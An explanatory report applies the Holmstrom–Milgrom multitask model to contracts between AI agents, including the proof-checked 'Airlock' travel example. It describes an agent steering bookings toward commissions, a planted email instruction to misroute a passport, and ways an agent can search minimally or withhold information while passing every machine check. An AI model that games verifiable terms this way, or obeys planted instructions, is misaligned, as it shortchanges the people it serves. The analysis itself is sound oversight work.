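# Multitask incentive distortion when only some terms of an agreement are verifiable

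## What it means for part of an agreement to be verifiable

Multitask incentive distortion is a loss that can arise when an agreement asks for several things and an outsider can check only some of them. Stronger enforcement of the checkable terms then makes performance on the others worse. Suppose a firm hires an AI agent to translate a forty-page supply contract from Portuguese into English. The translation must arrive by noon on Friday, in a given format, keep the original clause numbers, and be faithful to the meaning. A short program can check the timestamp, format and numbering at almost no cost. To check faithfulness, someone who reads both languages and knows some contract law has to compare the two texts, which may cost a good part of what the translation cost. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department,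 makes a similar distinction between kinds of work AI agents already do: programs can verify software, and its errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work.

The firm in this example is the beneficiary, the party that is to receive the performance, and whoever owes the translation is the performer. Economists call these two the principal and the agent, but writers on AI use "agent" for a system such as the one Reid and colleagues describe, a language model running in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools and observes the outcome. In this report, "agent" means only an AI agent, while a performer may be an AI agent, a person, a firm or a state. In most agreements, each side owes the other something. The firm here owes a fee, and for that obligation the firm is the performer and the translator's side is the beneficiary.

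*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) seeks to explain why employment contracts so often specify a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist, and applies the same reasoning to builders. Contracts for home remodelling seldom reward or penalise the completion date, although delays are common and can be very disruptive for the homeowner, and such a clause would be easy to write. Contracts for commercial construction often have one. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial work is more standardised, so a commercial buyer can specify its quality and monitor it. A homeowner cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a builder whose pay depends on the date has a reason to supply less of them. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that home contracts change so often during the work that a completion clause would soon be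 void. The argument about quality does not depend on the date being hard to measure, so it applies even when a machine can check the date perfectly.

### Observable and verifiable

Observing a performance is different from being able to prove it, though people often confuse the two. If nobody at the firm reads Portuguese, the firm can't observe whether the translation is faithful, and it may learn of a mistake only when a dispute arises two years later. Suppose instead that the firm's own lawyer is bilingual, reads the draft, and finds that clause 14 has turned a duty to deliver into an option to deliver. Both sides can now see the error. But if the enforcer is a payment program that releases the fee, it can't read the clause, and it can't rely on the lawyer's word, since a firm that wanted its money back might complain about a perfect translation too. The program can verify that the file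 arrived at 11:52, because it can check this without relying on anyone's word.

Contract theorists call the middle case "observable but nonverifiable", meaning that all the contracting parties see the variable but the court does not (Tirole, *Incomplete Contracts*, 1999). *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, adds that the parties may be unable to describe the desired action in advance, in which case they cannot write it into the contract even if they can observe it later. The paper also refers to a court "or some other contract-enforcer", a broader term that is useful when the enforcer may be a short computer program.

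A term is verifiable if somebody can prove its fulfilment to whoever enforces the agreement, whether a court, an arbitrator or a program. It is unverifiable if it matters to the beneficiary and nobody can prove this, even if both parties know the truth. Verifiability therefore depends on the enforcer as well as the term. The payment program cannot check clause 14, but a judge with an expert witness could probably settle the matter in an afternoon. Verifiability also depends partly on money. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, points out that many economic models assume perfect and costless enforcement, whereas real parties spend substantial resources on enforcing promises and real courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. If the translation cost forty dollars, no one will call the expert witness, so its faithfulness is unverifiable in practice.

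A clever contract can often bring out what both parties know, a complication that economists have argued over at length. Tirole gives the example of a research unit that may or may not produce an innovation worth V to its customer. Nobody can describe the innovation beforehand, but the contract can provide that the unit offers a technique, which the customer either buys at a price fixed in advance or refuses without paying. A customer who wants the technique has to pay for it, so the court needs to know only whether the customer accepted, not what the technique was worth.

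This works less well if the parties can renegotiate after a refusal, because the customer can turn down a good technique and then bargain for it again. If they split the gains evenly, the customer gets it for V/2 and so will not pay a contract price above that. Tirole also notes that no such device reliably reveals the truth about past services that no longer affect anyone's payoff. Translation seems to be a poor candidate too, because a firm that has read the draft can keep a copy. It therefore loses little by refusing, and a refusal is weak evidence that the draft was bad.

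Parties can also appoint a judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a proposal for binding AI agents to formal agreements, lets the parties fix an AI model and its prompt at signing and then treats that model's verdict as the truth. This makes the verdict verifiable, but the verdict may not track how faithful a translation is, and a translator might benefit from learning what the judge model rates highly.

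### What enforcement adds

Economists call it hidden action when the beneficiary cannot see what the performer does. Hidden action brings moral hazard, meaning that the performer may, even without ill will, do things that raise its own payoff but lower the two parties' combined payoff. The AI agent in the example could translate the contract in one quick pass, or it could go back over every defined term and cross-reference. Going back over them uses more computing time, which somebody pays for, but the two files look alike at noon on Friday.

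The usual remedy is to tie pay to a result that the enforcer can verify. In the simplest version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out, the payment is

t = f + kπ,

where π is the verified result, f is a fixed sum and k is the slope, or incentive intensity. What draws extra effort is the slope. A translator who gets $400 whatever happens has a decent fee and no marginal incentive, that is, no gain from doing a little more. A translator who gets $300 plus $10 for every hour saved before Friday noon gains $10 by finishing an hour sooner. Enforcement strength, written α from here on, is this marginal gain on the verifiable term. A strict deadline bunches it all at one point: with a $200 penalty for lateness, finishing at nine instead of ten earns nothing, but finishing at 11:59 instead of 12:01 is worth $200.

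The parties can increase α by raising the stakes or by making the check more reliable. The second way is less obvious but matters more for AI. If the firm notices a late file only half the time, a risk-neutral translator treats a $200 penalty as a certain penalty of about $100. With a timestamp that never fails, the same clause carries the full $200 penalty, so enforcement is stronger even though the contract hasn't changed.

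Enforcement need not involve payment. Under a penalty clause, the performer can still break the term and pay the penalty, but an upload page that rejects any file in the wrong format removes that option. Ciliberto and colleagues want this blocking kind of enforcement between AI agents. They argue that compensation cannot undo every harm and that a legal obligation does not by itself give an AI agent any reason to care about breaching it. Blocking still seems to affect incentives, even though no money changes hands over the format. If the fee is payable only when the file is accepted, getting the format right is worth the whole fee to the performer.

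Blocking can also target activities that compete with the agreed work. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing activities less attractive, so constraints can substitute for pay. A firm that barred its translator from other jobs until Friday would free time for faithfulness as much as for punctuality. Whether blocking reduces effort on the unverifiable terms therefore depends on which activities it blocks.

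### Attestation and machine-checkable proof

Two technologies have recently extended what a program can verify. One is attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes it as covering the exact code and configuration. The hardware is needed because a signature made by ordinary software shows only that the holder of a key produced the record. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains, an operator who secretly swapped the model could still produce well-formed, properly signed records. In the general scheme described in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler et al.), a remote party uses such evidence to decide whether to trust the machine.

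For the translation, an attestation could establish that the agreed model processed the original file with the agreed instructions and that nobody altered the output afterwards, but not that the output was any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explicitly states the same limit for a public agency that uses a model to score grant proposals. The attestation certifies the model, the scoring rubric and the input, but not the quality of the decision.

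A machine-checkable proof is a formal argument written so that a small program can check every step. Readers who trust the program don't need to trust the author, because the program rejects a false step no matter who wrote it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language made for such proofs. Within about a day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

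One item on their list was a check that no proof checker can do. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the formal statement to make sure that the 17 million lines proved the Riemann hypothesis. A checker also cannot tell whether a theorem is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35. An AI agent could likewise prove that every clause number in the Portuguese text appears once, and in order, in the English one. But nobody has a formal statement of "faithful to the meaning" that the parties would accept as expressing what they want, so a checker cannot test for it.

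### The question, and two effects that look alike

These tools make some previously unverifiable terms verifiable and make the checks on others more certain, which raises α on those terms. The question is whether faithfulness stays the same, as one would suppose. One way to test this is to keep the agreement, its purpose and the performer fixed, and enforce the verifiable terms first weakly and then strongly. The comparison would show whether performance on the unverifiable terms falls, and by how much.

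In an invented example, the translator delivers a day late under a loose deadline and gets 96 clauses in 100 right. Under a strict deadline, it delivers on time but gets 91 right, so the distortion is five clauses. If it got 91 right under both deadlines, it would be a mediocre translator, but there would be no distortion. The comparison must also hold the firm's purpose fixed, because a firm that asks for a rough draft by noon and gets one has received what it ordered. The firm may still think the strict deadline is worth the loss of five clauses if the deal would otherwise have collapsed on Friday afternoon.

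Failure to perform an unverifiable term is therefore not evidence of distortion. Distortion means that enforcing the verifiable terms reduced performance of the unverifiable one, which requires that there was some performance to reduce. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume there was. Teachers in their model teach some higher-order thinking without being paid for it, and workers may enjoy working up to a limit. They point out that this assumption can matter a good deal when there are several tasks, though it hardly matters in single-task models. The residual motive, s, is whatever produces this unpaid work. In people it may be goodwill or concern for reputation, and in an AI agent it would be dispositions acquired in training. If s is zero, the translator never put any effort into faithfulness, so a stricter deadline cannot reduce that effort.

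Diversion is a fall in effort on an unverifiable term caused by stronger enforcement of a verifiable one. It is easy to mistake for displacement, in which a check blocks one way of cheating and people switch to another that no check covers. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested basics, which would be diversion without any rule being broken. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher who instead cheated on the measured task itself. She taught ninth grade in Greenville, South Carolina, and was caught in 1989 having given her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. It would be displacement if the state then locked up the question papers and a teacher like her began altering the answer sheets.

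Diversion can happen without dishonesty. It requires a residual motive and tasks that compete, meaning that more work on one makes work on the other harder. Economists call such tasks cost substitutes. Displacement requires a performer who gains by cheating and another way to cheat that remains open at an acceptable cost. It can happen even when the performer has plenty of time and attention. Total cheating may still fall if the second way is more expensive or riskier than the first.

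Diversion and displacement can be hard for the beneficiary to tell apart. Suppose a translation agency used to bill for pages it had not translated, and now meets a page-count check by filling those pages with text nobody has reviewed. This displacement produces the same unfaithful translation of a contract as diversion by an honest translator in a hurry. One rough test is to give the performer more time, which should reduce diversion but has no particular reason to reduce displacement.

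## What machine checks between AI agents cover and what they leave out

Diversion can arise only when an agreement contains both verifiable and unverifiable terms, so it matters which terms an enforcement scheme can verify. Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues, proposes a detailed scheme for agreements between AI agents. The performer's agent must prove before each action that the action will comply with the agreed terms, whereas a payment program that inspects a timestamp checks work after it is done. Software blocks any action that lacks a valid proof.

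### The travel contract

In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business, and the family can't inspect it. The agency's side is the performer for the trip, and the family is the performer only for paying the 300 EUR fee.

The contract has three clauses, which must hold the whole time it runs, and a goal, which must be met before the agency can collect payment. Commitments, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 EUR. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a judge that both sides chose at signing. The goal is that the family has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the visa has been issued.

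A piece of software called the Airlock acts as a third party, holding the 300 EUR in escrow until the work is complete. It also holds the passport. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and has five tools, which let it rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. If the consulate refuses the visa, or thirty days pass, the Airlock returns the money to the family.

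### A proof with every call

Each tool comes with a model, a description of all the states that using it might lead to. A model of booking has to allow for a refusal, for a reply that never arrives and for a payment still in progress. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock writes out a statement for it to prove, called the obligation. Apart from a detail about timing, the obligation is:

for all states s and s′, if s fits what the agent can see, the clauses hold in s, and the tool's model allows s′ from s, then the clauses hold in s′.

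The statement covers every s that the agent cannot rule out, because the agent may not see everything. The model must also allow at least one outcome s′ from each such s. Otherwise a call missing from the model would pass, because "all its outcomes keep the clauses" is trivially true when there are no outcomes.

The agent writes a proof, or gets another program to write it, and a small checker goes through the steps. The call runs only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason as an error message. The Airlock has to write the obligation, which is the statement to be proved, because an agent that could choose the statement might pick one that was easy to prove and worthless to the family. Since conditions can change while the agent is looking for a proof, the proof must also cover the changes that the models allow during that time.

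For a booking, most of this comes down to arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros and the new booking can cost at most q, the budget part of the obligation is

b + q ≤ 2000.

The check allows a first night at 900 EUR, and two more at 500 each bring the total to 1,900. A fixed limit of 600 EUR a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have rejected the first booking. Ciliberto and colleagues count this flexibility as a main advantage of their design. The parties say what must stay true, and the agent may take any route that keeps it true, including routes the family would dislike.

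In the sample session, the agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere because it reasons that the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because no rating is on record, so the obligation is false and no proof of it can exist. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 EUR. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an address that isn't the consulate's, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can block both calls even though it can't recognise the self-interest or the planted instruction behind them.

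Claiming the fee works the same way, but the agent must prove that the goal holds. A claim fails while the visa is pending. Once the agent can prove the goal, the agency receives the 300 EUR without further approval from the family. Enforcement strength on the goal is therefore very high, because the whole fee depends on it and the check involves no discretion.

The travel contract does not require the family to approve the payment, which protects the agency from a client who complains about a perfectly good trip in order to keep the money. It also removes a crude sanction. A client who has to approve the payment can withhold it over a dreary hotel, fairly or unfairly, and that possibility gives an agency some reason to care about things the contract does not mention. The family's obligation can be fully verified, but the agency's can be verified only in part.

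### What holds for every agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction over operations that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever agent is inside the Airlock. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each later operation preserves them. For the Airlock's own routine steps, this follows from a certificate that the Airlock checked at the outset. For a call by the agent, it follows from a proof, accepted by the checker, that every resulting state the model allows satisfies the clauses.

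The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its requests, so the result covers careful agents, agents redirected by a malicious email, and agents that work for somebody else. It assumes a sound checker, correct Airlock software, accurate tool models and an agent that can act only through the Airlock. A further theorem shows that the agency collects the fee only if the goal held when settlement began, and that settlement or termination begins by the deadline.

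A guarantee that holds for every agent also holds for one that does nothing. An agent that stays idle for thirty days commits no money, sends the passport to nobody and books no hotel rated below 7. It keeps all three clauses, but the family only gets its 300 EUR back and has no trip.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The theorems are about safety, which includes deadlines because missing one is a bad event that happens at a definite time. The agent's reason to book anything is the fee, an ordinary incentive that depends only on whether the goal is met. Neither the clauses nor the goal covers how hard the agent looked for a hotel.

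### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

A proof inside the Airlock is about records and models, but the family cares about money, rooms and a passport. Ciliberto and colleagues name three conditions that must hold for the proof to establish anything about what the family cares about.

Coverage requires each tool's model to include every state the real operation can pass through, even those caused by outside changes. For example, a model that assumes prices stay fixed during a booking fails this condition if real prices can change. The agent could then give a valid proof that doesn't cover the actual outcome.

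Fidelity requires the records to go on describing the world correctly. For the budget, suppose the Airlock pays through numbered payment instructions, each with a spending limit. For instruction j, let r be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, u the limit that the payment provider issued, and a the amount that merchants have actually charged. Fidelity then means that at every moment

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

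The Airlock can secure the right-hand inequality by entering each instruction in the ledger before sending it. If it waited for receipts before making the entries, a merchant could charge against an instruction that wasn't yet in the ledger. Only the provider can secure the left-hand inequality, by refusing charges above the limit. If both inequalities hold for every instruction, total charges can't exceed the ledger total, which the clause caps at 2,000 EUR.

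Hotel bookings rely on outsiders even more. An authenticated confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the parties need separate grounds for believing that the hotel will hold the room.

Clauses are adequate if, given faithful records, they are enough to provide the protection the parties want. Part of this can be proved mathematically. The sum over payment instructions proves that the budget clause limits real spending, but no proof can confirm that somebody was right to choose limited spending as the protection required. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Every call could pass the checker and the trip would still be useless. They suggest that "formalizer" agents could draft the clauses and search for permitted outcomes that nobody wants, so that the parties can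 repair the contract before signing. They also allow for the parties accepting some risk that the protection is incomplete.

An agreement can fail on adequacy in two ways. It can omit a verifiable term, such as a requirement that the dates match, which the parties can fix by adding a clause. It can also omit an unverifiable term, such as "Look for a hotel as carefully as you would for your own family." A formalizer agent might well point out that this term is missing, but the parties would have no checkable term to replace it with.

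### What an agent can do while every clause holds

The list below is this report's analysis of the travel contract, not a finding by Ciliberto and colleagues. An agent could do any of these things and still supply a valid proof for every call and collect the full fee.

- It can search very little. It needs enough hotels rated 7 or above to fill three nights within the budget. Once it has those it can stop, whether it has looked at three hotels or sixty.
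- It can follow the commission. Belvedere dropped out only because it scored 5. If it had scored 7, the agent could have booked it ahead of a hotel rated 9 at the same price, and the log would have shown nothing out of order.
- It can spend freely. A total of 1,900 EUR satisfies the budget clause as well as 1,200 does, and if hotels pay commission as a percentage, the agency does better from 1,900.
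- It can put the family in a different hotel each night, because the goal requires a confirmed room for every night but not the same one.
- It can keep quiet. If the reviews mention that the pool will be shut that week, nothing obliges the agent to pass this on. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner had the same difficulty with a builder's helpful advice.

The changing hotels are a drafting mistake that a clause would fix. The search is harder to control. The parties could require the agent to book the highest-rated hotel among those it has submitted for rating, and the checker could enforce that, but the agent would still choose which hotels to submit. A clause against commissions would have a different problem, since a hotel could pay the agency outside the Airlock.

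None of this shows that the proofs make the agency's agent behave worse. An agent under no contract could do everything on the list and could also send the passport to a stranger. Diversion would require strict enforcement of the clauses to make the agent search less. One way this could happen is that finding proofs takes computing time that might otherwise go into comparing hotels. The travel contract's obligations are sums and short finite checks, which existing proof software can mostly handle, and a separate program can do the work. The proofs therefore probably take little effort away from the search, though they could take considerably more in a contract whose clauses need long proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should measure, among other things, proof-search time and requests that expire before the agent can prove them.

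### What the expert's rating establishes

The parties cannot write a formula for whether a hotel suits a family, so the contract relies on a judge model, which Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

A log entry showing an 8 for Aurora proves that the agreed model returned an 8 when given the agreed prompt and that particular evidence. The checker can then be certain that the booking meets the rating clause, but the rating itself is still an opinion, and the proof does not make it more reliable. A hotel might have worded its description to get a high rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues raise this case and propose that the parties test a prospective expert on borderline and adversarial examples, specify what evidence it receives and limit repeated requests. They add that evaluation is needed to determine how well these measures work and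 whether the procedure captures the judgement the parties had in mind.

The clause also uses only part of the information the expert provides, because it turns a ten-point scale into a pass mark. The agency therefore gains nothing by finding a 10 instead of a 7. The strict deadline in the translation example also put all the incentive at one point. Paying more for higher ratings would spread the incentive out, but it would also increase the reward for tailoring work to the judge model. Any contract that relies on a judge model has this problem.

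### Other schemes

Penetration testing, in which a client pays somebody to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, is a harder case than travel because the agent must be able to do dangerous things, but only in the right place. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a client that permits tests only on its own subdomains, using two harmless types of web request and at most 10,000 requests in total. The agent may not use local files or programs, and may report only to one dashboard. A monitor intercepts each attempted action and checks that the target is in scope, that the contract allows the action and doesn't specifically forbid it, that the budget still has room, and that any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. The monitor makes these checks itself, without needing proof from the agent.

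The main theorem again applies to every agent. The monitor adds an action to the record only if it passes all five tests, so the record of what happened always satisfies the contract, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor.

David and colleagues sort protections into those they can prove, best-effort mitigations, and those out of scope. Protection against abuse through the meaning of a permitted message is a best-effort mitigation. The monitor records where a message goes and how large it is, and a separate layer that inspects content may catch some abuse but carries no guarantee. Information hidden inside permitted content is out of scope. Intent is also out of scope, because a benign agent and a hostile one can leave identical records.

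They also note that no monitor of this kind can enforce "the agent will eventually find a vulnerability", because the agent might always find one later. This is a large omission for the client, which is paying the agent to find vulnerabilities. An agent that sent two hundred routine requests and reported no problems would have complied with the contract.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a marketplace in which agents with different owners write their working rules as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Each task has a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold, and the system verifies work in three tiers. When a task has only one correct output, the system compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. For high-value tasks, several agents do the same work and the system checks whether their results agree. Contested outputs go to a human.

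Agreement between agents is good evidence that an invoice total is correct, but weaker evidence that a hotel was well chosen, since two agents that both stop at the first acceptable result may well agree. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge a related weakness, that redundant checking degrades when the agents share a compromised model. They also state that the checks before execution "verify identity, not intent", and that the system does not guarantee that its human adjudicators are competent.

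In this design, an agent's reputation probably can't do much to reward what the three tiers miss, because it is a running average of the agent's verification scores. A good builder's reputation can reward such things because it comes from people talking about the builder. Pay varies with an agent's reputation, from 25 per cent below the base rate to 25 per cent above it, so the agent has a stronger and longer-lasting reason to do well on whatever the verification measures, and no new reason to do well on anything else.

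The scheme in *TessIndex* (2026) is closer to the travel contract, with money held in escrow until a group of verifiers agrees that the work meets its conditions. Every tool call or model call produces a signed receipt, which a third party compares with the condition for that step. The receipts record in detail what the agent did, but someone still has to write the conditions, and a step with no condition on quality will pass without a quality check.

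### What attestation adds and omits

The travel contract uses attestation to let each party verify which build of the Airlock is running before signing, so it doesn't matter who owns the machine. An agreement that depends on a checker needs this, because otherwise the parties would have to trust the host's claim that the checker is running.

The agency could go further and offer an attestation of its agent. If it also disclosed the agent's instructions, the family could confirm that they contain nothing about partner hotels. That would be some evidence about the residual motive, since an agent with no instructions about them has one less reason to neglect the family's interests. It would not rule out a preference the model picked up in training or show how thoroughly the agent searched on this occasion.

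Many companies would rather not disclose their code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent running secret code can prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot convince anyone that the code has a particular property. One remedy it describes is to have a language model read the code inside protected hardware and publish a score tied to the code's fingerprint. This gives the buyer an attested opinion, which has the same standing as the hotel rating.

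Even when everything is public, attestation does not show how well the work was done, as in the translation example, or whether the standard was good. Bicakci observes that if a rubric for scoring grant proposals favours a certain style, attestation shows only that the agency applied the flawed rubric consistently.

Newer work tries to attest agents' conduct as well as their identity. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints that follow from its authorised job. This makes some terms verifiable, but only those that someone can state as constraints on observed actions.

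The table sorts terms from these examples by how fully a machine can verify them. "Provable" terms include those verified by a monitor or a hardware signature, and the proof always depends on the assumptions in the last column.

| Standing | Term | What it rests on, or why it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Provable | Travel spending stays at or below 2,000 EUR | The payment provider refuses charges above each limit |
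| Provable | The passport goes only to the consulate | The agent has no other way to send it |
| Provable | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 | The Airlock records the expert's answer correctly |
| Provable | The agency collects only if three nights are booked and the visa granted | Hotels honour their confirmations, and the visa record is accurate |
| Provable | A penetration test stays within its targets and 10,000 requests | Every request passes through the monitor |
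| Provable | The agreed program ran on the stated input | The hardware and its signing keys are sound |
| Judged by a named procedure | The hotel suits the family | A model and prompt fixed at signing |
| Judged by a named procedure | The output of a high-value task is right | Agreement among several agents that did the same work |
| Judged by a named procedure | A contested output is acceptable | A human adjudicator |
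| Unchecked | The agent searched widely | The contract says nothing about hotels it never considered |
| Unchecked | The agent ignored commission when choosing among qualifying hotels | Any hotel rated 7 or above passes |
| Unchecked | The agent passed on useful things it noticed | Nobody can list them in advance |
| Unchecked | The penetration tester looked hard for weaknesses | A short, careless test keeps every limit |
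| Unchecked | A permitted message means what it should | Content screening may catch some abuse, without a guarantee |

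## How enforcing one term can weaken another in the Holmström–Milgrom model

A travel agency's agent that looks at three hotels instead of sixty breaks no clause, but it might have looked at only three even without any clauses. Whether strict clauses cause the thin search depends on how a performer divides its effort and how that division changes when one part of the work pays better. Holmström and Milgrom model this choice and show that enforcement can do harm even when nobody cheats and the check is flawless.

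### What the performer chooses

The translator from the earlier example decides how much effort e₁ to put into the verifiable term, punctuality, and how much effort e₂ to put into the unverifiable one, faithfulness. Effort can mean hours, attention or computing time. The enforcer receives a signal of the first effort only,

x = e₁ + ε,

where ε is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ₁². For a timestamp that never fails, σ₁ is zero. Pay is a straight line in the signal,

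pay = αx + β,

so β is a fixed sum and the slope α is the enforcement strength.

The work costs the performer C(e₁, e₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for work that the performer enjoys, so C is net of whatever the performer gets out of the work itself, and it can fall at first as effort rises. This is how the residual motive enters the model. Subscripts stand for derivatives. C₁ is the marginal cost of e₁, and C₁₁ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises with e₁. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, so it is positive when the tasks are cost substitutes.

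A performer that dislikes risk values uncertain pay at less than its average. With normally distributed errors and the particular utility function that Holmstrom and Milgrom use, the discount comes to exactly ½rα²σ₁², where r measures risk aversion and is zero for a risk-neutral performer. The deal is therefore worth

αe₁ + β − C(e₁, e₂) − ½rα²σ₁²

to the performer. The beneficiary gets the value of the work, B(e₁, e₂), and hands over the pay. Adding the two positions cancels the pay and leaves the joint surplus,

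B(e₁, e₂) − C(e₁, e₂) − ½rα²σ₁².

The fixed sum β drops out because it only divides the surplus between the two parties. If they can bargain over β, both will want the α that maximizes the surplus.

The model assumes that pay is linear in measured performance. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, defends this assumption with the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target. If the month is nearly over and the target is out of reach, she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month, and she may do the same once she has met it. Under linear pay, the next sale earns her the same amount regardless of her earlier sales. He and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a linear contract is optimal when the performer can watch results come in and adjust, given some assumptions about the performer's utility and the noise. Many machine-checked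 terms, such as a deadline or a minimum rating, are cut-offs, which the linear model doesn't directly describe.

### Deriving equation (7)

The performer adds effort to each task until the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal pay. Punctuality earns α per unit, so the performer stops adding effort to it where C₁ = α. Faithfulness earns nothing, so the performer stops where C₂ = 0, with no residual motive to do more.

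Now raise α slightly, and write e₁′ and e₂′ for the resulting change in each effort per unit of α. Both stopping conditions must go on holding, which requires

C₁₁e₁′ + C₁₂e₂′ = 1

C₁₂e₁′ + C₂₂e₂′ = 0.

The second line gives

e₂′ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)e₁′.

Each extra unit of work on punctuality diverts C₁₂/C₂₂ units of work from faithfulness. Substituting the expression into the first line gives e₁′ = 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂), which is positive because the cost function is convex, so a higher α makes the performer work harder on the term that pays.

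A small increase in α changes the joint surplus by

(B₁ − C₁)e₁′ + (B₂ − C₂)e₂′ − rασ₁²,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the beneficiary of a little more work on each task. At the best α this change is zero. Substituting α for C₁, zero for C₂ and the diversion formula for e₂′, then dividing through by e₁′ and collecting the terms in α, gives the equation that Holmstrom and Milgrom number (7):

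α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a little more punctuality minus the value of the faithfulness it displaces. The denominator grows with the noise in the measure and with the performer's dislike of risk. The bracketed term is 1/e₁′, which is large when the performer barely responds to pay. In that case, a higher α puts more risk on the performer and produces little extra work.

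The formula holds only if the best arrangement has positive effort on both tasks. It contains the cross-derivative of C but not that of B. A client may think a punctual translation is useless unless it is faithful, and this will affect the sizes of B₁ and B₂, but diversion occurs because more effort on one task raises the performer's marginal cost of effort on the other.

If B₁ is smaller than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, the numerator is negative and the formula gives a negative α, which is a penalty for being early. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a performer can often make its measured performance worse without effort. A translator, for example, can hold on to the finished file, so a penalty for earliness would only cause delay. The best the beneficiary can do then is set α = 0, which leaves a valuable and perfectly measurable term unenforced.

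### Perfect checks and risk-neutral performers

If the check never errs, σ₁ is zero, the bottom line of equation (7) becomes 1, and

α = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.

The expression is the same if the performer is risk-neutral (r = 0). A machine-checkable proof that the translator kept every clause number removes any doubt about the numbering, so the noise term drops out of the formula, but the subtraction in the numerator remains.

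Perfect measurement still helps the beneficiary. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an activity has an error-free measure, a linear contract can set it at any desired level without a risk cost. The beneficiary then has complete control over e₁ and should hold e₁ below the level it would want if it cared only about punctuality.

Holmstrom explains the intuition in his lecture, using a second task that is measured poorly rather than not at all. At full strength, α = B₁, the performer values each bit of punctuality as much as the beneficiary does. The last bit of punctuality then costs as much as it yields, so a very small cut in α loses almost nothing there. The same cut lowers the marginal cost of work on the other task, where a little more work is worth more than it costs. A small cut from full strength is therefore always a gain when the tasks are substitutes. Holmstrom adds that how far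 to cut depends on how well the beneficiary can measure the second task and how strongly the two tasks compete.

This conflicts with Holmstrom's 1979 informativeness principle, which says that pay should depend on any signal that carries additional information about the performer's effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the principle applies only where effort has a single dimension. A proof is about as informative as a signal can be, but when there are two tasks, that alone does not justify tying pay to it.

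### Proposition 1 and the home contractor

The paper's starkest result concerns the builder from the opening example, whose contract to remodel a home usually has no completion clause. Let e₁ be the builder's attention to finishing on time and e₂ the attention to courtesy, detail and helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that both draw on one pool of attention, so the builder's cost depends only on the total e₁ + e₂. Cost is lowest at some total ē, because the builder is content to work up to that point and dislikes going beyond it. The homeowner values both kinds of attention, but the job is worth nothing if e₂ = 0, even if it is finished on time.

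By Proposition 1, the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage (α = 0), even if the builder is risk neutral. The proof compares the cases α < 0, α = 0 and α > 0.

With α = 0, the builder works a total of ē and doesn't mind how it is split, so the homeowner can ask for the split that makes the job most valuable. The surplus is the job's positive value minus C(ē), and the builder bears no risk.

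When α is above zero, the builder is paid for an hour spent on punctuality but not for an hour spent on quality. Both hours cost him the same, so he spends all his time on punctuality. The job is then worth nothing, and the surplus is at most −C(ē), because no total costs less than ē. Compared with the fixed wage, the homeowner and builder together lose at least the whole value the job would have had.

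If α is negative, the builder puts no effort into punctuality and at most ē into quality. The homeowner could ask for the same effort under a fixed wage without exposing the builder to risk, so the homeowner gains nothing from a negative α either.

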